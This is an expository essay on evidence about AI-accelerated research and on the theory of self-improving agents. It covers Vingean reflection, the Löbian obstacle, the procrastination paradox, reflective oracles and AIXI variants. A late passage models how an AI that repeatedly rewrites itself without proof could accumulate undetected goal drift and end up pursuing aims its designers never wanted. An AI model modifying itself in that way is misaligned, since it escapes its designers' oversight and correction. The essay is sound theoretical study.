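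Finding better algorithms also takes computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, and only labour increases, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling progress therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because the easiest discoveries are made first, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

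Ten times the labour for twice the progress looks like steeply diminishing returns in one part of the loop, but Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the same evidence counts in favour of an intelligence explosion because of another part. He divides the loop into three links: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort leads to better models. Since the index rose by only about two years' worth of earlier progress while labour grew enormously, he concludes that the first link is much stronger than he had thought.

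Davidson changes his mind less about computing bottlenecks and the link from effort to better models. The speed-up is evidence against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, that extra labour hardly helps unless compute also grows faster. It doesn't test the more moderate view that a shortage of compute will limit progress to several times today's pace. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several of them. Davidson thinks the evidence on the link from effort to better models is slightly favourable, since some of the progress in late 2025 seems to have come more easily than before.

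A single doubling doesn't show whether the loop will keep accelerating. Suppose progress on the index was 10 points a year and is now 20. It might stay at 20, which would be ordinary progress at a faster rate, or go on to 40 and 80, which would be the beginning of an explosion. Cotra argues that even staying at 20 requires AI's contribution to keep growing, because each new discovery is harder than the last and the human workforce grows only at its old rate. If the acceleration compounds instead, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson thinks it "could still go either way".

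## Whether an agent can reason about its own improved versions

An agent deciding whether to build a successor has to judge it in advance, while a tester can run the successor and record its score. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) starts from Orseau and Ring's embedded measure, which ranks initial programs by their expected consequences, and points out that a self-improving system makes the same kind of choice between programs whenever it decides what its next version should be. AIXI avoids having to judge its future versions by assuming that it will keep choosing the best actions. An embedded agent sees its future versions as part of the world, so it has to work out whether they will behave as it wants.

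This lets the agent compare radical changes, such as becoming a program spread over many computers, with leaving its code alone, and use the same reasoning for both. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between building a successor that shares your goals and making sure your own goals stay the same. The difficulty is that the agent's world now contains something that reasons as it does, and there are strict limits to what a system of logic can prove about itself.

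### Trusting what one cannot predict

The programmers of Deep Blue could not predict its moves against Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky writes in *Vingean reflection* that they still had good reason to believe it would try to win, because they knew how it searched through possible games. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* generalises this into the "Vingean principle", named after the writer Vernor Vinge. A designer can't check what a smarter successor would do in every situation, because a successor whose every action it could predict would not be smarter.

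The principle applies to successors whose thinking would take the designer too long to reproduce, which does not include every successor with a higher score. P1 has a higher Υ than P0, for example, but any program that can write P1 can also predict all its answers. The research agenda compares a military drone with an AI general that runs a whole war. Programmers might verify that the drone obeys its rules of engagement, but the general would have to invent strategies that nobody had considered.

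Vingean reflection means reasoning about such a successor in abstract terms. Demski and Garrabrant give the everyday example of planning a route through an unfamiliar city without planning each step, trusting that one's future self will handle the details. Standard expected utility theory cannot describe this because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Under that assumption, an agent that knew its successor's code would also know all of the successor's actions.

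MIRI's *New report* (2015) recommends studying agents that use formal proofs. According to the report, real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but a proof can establish something about all of a program's actions without listing them.

### An agent that acts on proofs

Fallenstein and Soares's agent has two parts. A fallback policy supplies a default action for each observation, such as doing nothing. A suggester, which may be clever but isn't fully trusted, looks for a better action. With each suggestion, it must submit a formal proof that the action has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof mechanically and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, or the default if it isn't. Anyone who believes that the axioms prove only true statements can conclude that the agent does at least as well as its fallback, however bad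 the suggester is.

An action may also replace the agent's program. To approve such a rewrite, the agent has to prove three things:

1. The value of the rewrite is the utility that the new version can expect, averaged over what it might observe next. (The calculation includes a term for the chance that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down.)
2. The new version's fallback does at least as well as the old one.
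3. The new version does at least as well as its own fallback.

Suppose agent Q0 has P0 as its fallback, and its suggester proposes turning it into Q1, which is identical except that its fallback is P1. The second point is easy to prove because P1 earns at least as much as P0 in both A and B. For the third, Q0 can read Q1's code and establish that Q1 will either follow P1 or have a valid proof that its action is at least as good. We used the same argument to justify trusting Q0. Q0 must still infer that a statement is true from the existence of a proof of it.

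### The Löbian obstacle

That last step conflicts with a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a system of axioms can prove that if a certain statement has a proof, then the statement is true. Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove the statement itself. In symbols, where □P means that P is provable,

□(□P → P) → □P.

If a system could prove that whatever it proves is true, it could prove every statement, including 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove this about itself.

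Suppose an agent Q0 is considering rewriting itself as Q1, and both use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Q0 can't prove that ZFC proves only truths, so it has to reject Q1, even though the rewrite is obviously safe. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle. Q0 could avoid it by working out in advance how Q1 would respond to every observation, but then Q0 would be doing all of Q1's thinking itself.

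However, Q0 could approve a rewrite into plain P1. Plain P1 has no suggester and never departs from its fallback, so approving it requires no trust in future proofs. In this model, then, the agent can accept a better program that no longer improves itself, but not one that will keep improving itself by the same method, as recursive self-improvement requires.

Adding an axiom that everything the new version proves is true would not safely remove the obstacle if both versions use the same theory. Löb's theorem would then let them prove that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback's action, so Q0 would approve anything its suggester offered. For example, it could "prove" that answering 1 in environment A is as good as answering 0.

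Löb's theorem can also lead to a bad choice in the present. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own code and can take either $5 or $10. It looks for a proof that taking the $5 would bring it more money, and takes the $10 if it finds none. If the agent proved the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", it would take the $5. "I take the $10" would then be false, and in logic an if-statement with a false condition is true. A proof of the statement would make it true, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

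### The button that nobody presses

Too much trust in a future self can be as harmful as too little. In Fallenstein and Soares's example, an agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves it in exactly the same situation at the next step.

The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or find a sound argument that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that waiting is fine, because the button gets pressed either way. Each later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. Each version relies on the next, without any evidence that a later one will act.

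The agent can formalise this argument if it has the axiom that its future proofs are sound. With only ZFC, it can't conclude that the button will get pressed just because its next version will have a proof that it will be. It therefore can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. In this sense, the Löbian obstacle prevents the paradox in ZFC, and any way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

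### Ways around the obstacle

The simplest remedy uses a series of theories. T₀ is ZFC, T₁ adds the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, which can approve one that reasons in T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent reasons in ZFC and can't approve another successor this way. Starting with T₁₀₀ would allow a hundred rewrites, about as many as the fallback version of Chalmers's argument needs. But each new version would accept fewer proofs than the one before, so in that respect the agent would get weaker with each rewrite.

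The levels go down here for much the same reason as in Alexander's theorem, where a designer that fully understands and trusts its successor always ranks above it. Fallenstein and Soares also describe a more promising result, an infinite sequence of theories that prove only truths, in which each theory trusts the next. This trust covers only claims like "at every time t, the AI has not yet destroyed the world", which a computer could check for any particular t. Alexander's theorem doesn't exclude such a sequence, because his designers must also trust their successors about which programs are valid names for ordinals, and those claims are not of this form.

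This result can also cover long-run utility. If the utilities and weights are computable, the claim that one plan has at least as much total utility as another is equivalent to a claim about all pairs of finite times. For every pair, the first plan's utility up to one time, plus the most it could still add, is at least the second plan's utility up to the other time. An agent in the infinite sequence can trust its successor's proofs of such claims and approve any number of rewrites.

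The obstacle also affects Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than carrying on. Fallenstein and Soares argue that it can't prove that another Gödel machine with the same axioms is safe, or that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on. If its axioms were inconsistent, the machine could prove anything, so if it carried on, it might adopt the best possible policy by luck. It can't rule this out because it can't prove that its axioms are consistent. These limits don't contradict Schmidhuber's theorem, which concerns only the rewrites that the machine accepts.

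An agent could instead reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This removes the obstacle but doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to trust its later versions. Fallenstein and Soares also mention a probabilistic system in which the procrastination paradox arises in almost the same form.

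Demski and colleagues sketch some positive results. They define one stage of an agent as trusting another if the first would not prefer to modify the second. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever response it would have been best to commit to in advance. In one version, the agent chooses a whole policy at once. It's easy to prove that such an agent gains nothing by modifying itself, but the proof is unsatisfying because the agent has already chosen every future action, leaving nothing for a smarter later self to work out.

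Another version chooses one response at a time, so its different stages may fail to coordinate. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other self will press red with probability p, red is worth 5p and green is worth 10(1 − p), so it presses red whenever p exceeds 2/3. The theorem for this version requires the assumption that such situations don't arise. Demski and colleagues admit that the agent then trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" and not because of how it makes decisions.

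Both theorems also assume that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's utility depends only on its effective behaviour, so no environment rewards or punishes particular code. The assumption is reasonable, since an environment could otherwise punish agents for staying the same, but it restores part of the separation between agent and environment that the embedded measures had removed. An agent that has no reason to change itself is stable, which is useful for safety but is not the same as improving.

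In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in verification and language models makes it worth requiring self-modifying programs to supply a proof with each change. The Löbian obstacle doesn't stop people from using such a system. They can trust ZFC from outside, as mathematicians do, even though a program that reasons in ZFC can't prove that ZFC is sound.

### Universal agents with equals in their world

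AIXI has a problem of its own with self-reference. It considers every computable environment, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so a world that contains another AIXI is not among its hypotheses. Several variants try to correct this:

| Agent | How it treats its own future actions | Can its hypotheses include agents as powerful as itself? |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Plans them | No |
| Reflective AIXI | Plans them | Yes |
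| Joint AIXI | Models them together with percepts | No |
| Self-AIXI | Predicts them separately from percepts | Yes, if it has a reflective oracle |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Predicts them together with percepts | Yes |

An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Giving AIXI an ordinary oracle doesn't help, because some program could query the oracle about its own next output and then output the opposite. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) uses a "reflective" oracle, which can answer at random in such cases. Given a program and a number p, it must answer yes if the program's probability of outputting 1 is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may give either answer.

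A program could query an oracle on whether the program itself outputs 1 with a probability above 0.5, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above 0.5, the oracle would return yes and the program would always output 0, which is a contradiction. If it were below 0.5, the oracle would return no and the program would always output 1, which is also a contradiction. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.5, with the oracle returning yes half the time. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) proves that an oracle exists that can consistently answer all such questions.

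The oracle also solves a problem about agents that learn about each other. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies the other might follow, and each works out its best response. That response may not be on the other agent's list. Adding it changes the other agent's beliefs and hence its best response, which may now be missing from the first agent's list. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses the class of all environments that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. This class is large enough to include the agents that reason about it.

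Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a predictor with such an oracle converges to perfect predictions in any environment of this class, even one that always outputs the bit the predictor considers less likely, where it learns to give each bit a probability of 0.5. Reflective AIXI can therefore learn that its environment contains agents equal to itself. Roughly speaking, it then plays a Nash equilibrium with them, in which no agent could gain by changing only its own policy.

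Fallenstein and colleagues add that reflective oracles do not exist in the real world. Wyeth and Hutter are unsure how reflective AIXI treats recursive self-improvement because the agent has unlimited computing power. Such an agent has no use for faster code, which is one of the main things a real program could gain by rewriting itself.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces most of AIXI's planning with self-prediction. It learns to predict its own behavior, uses those predictions to estimate the value of each action, and takes the action with the highest estimate. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this with how people plan, since we don't know in advance which strategy we will end up following.

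The original paper tried to prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, finds two gaps in the proof. First, the proof assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers, but gives no example where this is true. Reflective oracles provide such an example. Second, the proof assumes, in effect, that the agent already knows it would act well in situations it has never been in.

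Wyeth illustrates the second gap with an agent on an island. It wants to reach another island and swims very well, but once in the water it could choose to sink. Suppose the other island is worth 1, staying put is worth 0.9 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent thinks it will swim with probability q, jumping in is worth q, so it jumps only if q is above 0.9. An agent that starts with q = 0.8 will stay where it is and never discover that it would have swum. This resembles the Löbian obstacle, though it involves no proofs, because the agent rejects a good plan when it can't be sure that its later self will carry it out.

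*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) fills the gap by making Self-AIXI occasionally choose an action at random. The agent then keeps testing its beliefs about itself, and in the long run it comes within a small margin of the best it can do from its current position, though that may not be much. Random exploration would eventually make the agent jump into the water, but it might also make the agent sink. A program that explored rewrites of its own code this way could destroy itself before it learned which ones were safe.

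### A failure in the simplest environment

Joint AIXI is Wyeth and Hutter's name for an agent that treats its actions and percepts as one sequence and looks for laws that explain all of it. They test it in about the simplest environment possible, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. A person would notice the pattern within a few rounds.

For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI provably never becomes permanently confident that the next reward will match its action, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct rewards tends to 0. For AIXI, that probability never falls below a positive constant, because one of its hypotheses is that the environment copies the action, and this hypothesis is always right. Joint AIXI fails because its belief in each hypothesis also depends on how well the hypothesis predicts the agent's actions, so a hypothesis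 can gain credibility even if it is wrong about the rewards.

The remedy is to normalise joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol, which can add up to less than 1. If it assigns probability 0.6 to the right reward and 0.1 to the wrong one, normalisation divides both by 0.7, which makes them about 0.86 and 0.14. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this change, the agent's predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment where the interaction goes on forever, whatever actions the agent takes. But Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance of death, so the normalised agent can no longer predict its own death in that way.

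Neither result settles how joint AIXI would behave. The failure requires an uncomputable sequence of actions chosen to cause trouble, and the agent might never choose such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

### When the agent's actions go wrong

Self-reflective AIXI, from Wyeth's forum post, combines joint prediction with a reflective oracle. Wyeth designed it for cases where something interferes with the agent's actions. In one example, a robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, and radiation in one room flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back to the room, each time planning to behave properly, because it plans its actions and never predicts them. Self-reflective AIXI can learn from experience that it misbehaves there.

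Wyeth argues that the agent's estimates of each action's value converge to the true values, which include the effects of the interference. This requires the interference to follow a rule that a program with the oracle can compute, and to leave every action some minimum chance of happening. The agent plans only one step ahead, because planning further would assume that it will control its later actions. But an agent that doesn't assume this may avoid jumping into water, because it can't count on being able to make itself swim afterward.

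Wyeth also tried to prove that an agent with enough initial confidence in its own future choices would perform almost optimally. According to a note added to the post, the theorem is "currently broken". The proof doesn't cover the case where the agent underestimates the value of actions it doesn't take, and Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

In the same post, Wyeth gives up hope that the theory of AIXI can deal directly with limited computing power. An agent as powerful as AIXI would have no use for a calculator or scratch paper. This is a serious gap for a theory of self-improvement, because getting better tools is one of the main ways a limited system can improve.

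Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence, a theory by Meulemans and colleagues, is the most developed of these approaches. Its agents form beliefs about whole universes, each containing both the agent and its environment. If the true universe is among an agent's hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge to the truth, even while other agents are learning. Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is a universal predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor, which provides an alternative to reflective oracles. They also prove that each such agent's policy eventually becomes nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself.

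The theory gives more weight to universes that contain similar agents, because these take fewer bits to describe. Describing two copies of a 1,000-bit program takes little more than 1,000 bits, compared with about 2,000 for two unrelated programs of that length. A successor that inherits most of its designer's code is similar to its designer in this sense, so the theory might help the designer predict some of the successor's behaviour.

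Meulemans and colleagues don't include self-modification among their goals for a theory of embedded intelligence. They call for hypotheses that cover all computable policies, environments and universes, and for an ideal agent that is itself one of the policies considered. The theory can describe a program that rewrites itself, since such a program follows a single policy, but it doesn't explain how an agent should choose between rewrites.

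### Improvement without proof

None of these difficulties refutes the self-improvement premise, which requires that a system be able to create a better one, not that it prove beforehand that the new one is better. Today's systems that edit their own code keep changes that do well on tests, and human engineers improve machines without proving that their own reasoning is sound. The Löbian obstacle is at most what Chalmers calls a defeater. A system that could build a better successor might decline to do so because it lacks a proof, but a less cautious system would go ahead.

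The risk of self-modification without proof grows with the number of rewrites. Suppose each rewrite has a 1% chance of damaging the system's goals in a way that no test detects. After 100 rewrites, the chance that the goals are still intact is about 37%. With a 0.1% risk per rewrite, that chance is about 90%. The system could therefore become more capable at every step and still end up pursuing something its first designers never wanted. Formal proof is attractive because it might make the risk per rewrite small enough for a long series of rewrites.

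A better measure would not remove these difficulties. Suppose someone found the right ρ and u for Orseau and Ring's formula, so that it scored every program correctly. It could rank Q1 above Q0, and an evaluator could see that the rewrite was worth making. Q0 would still reject the rewrite, because working out the correct score requires facts about the future that Q0, which reasons in ZFC, cannot prove about a machine that also reasons in ZFC.
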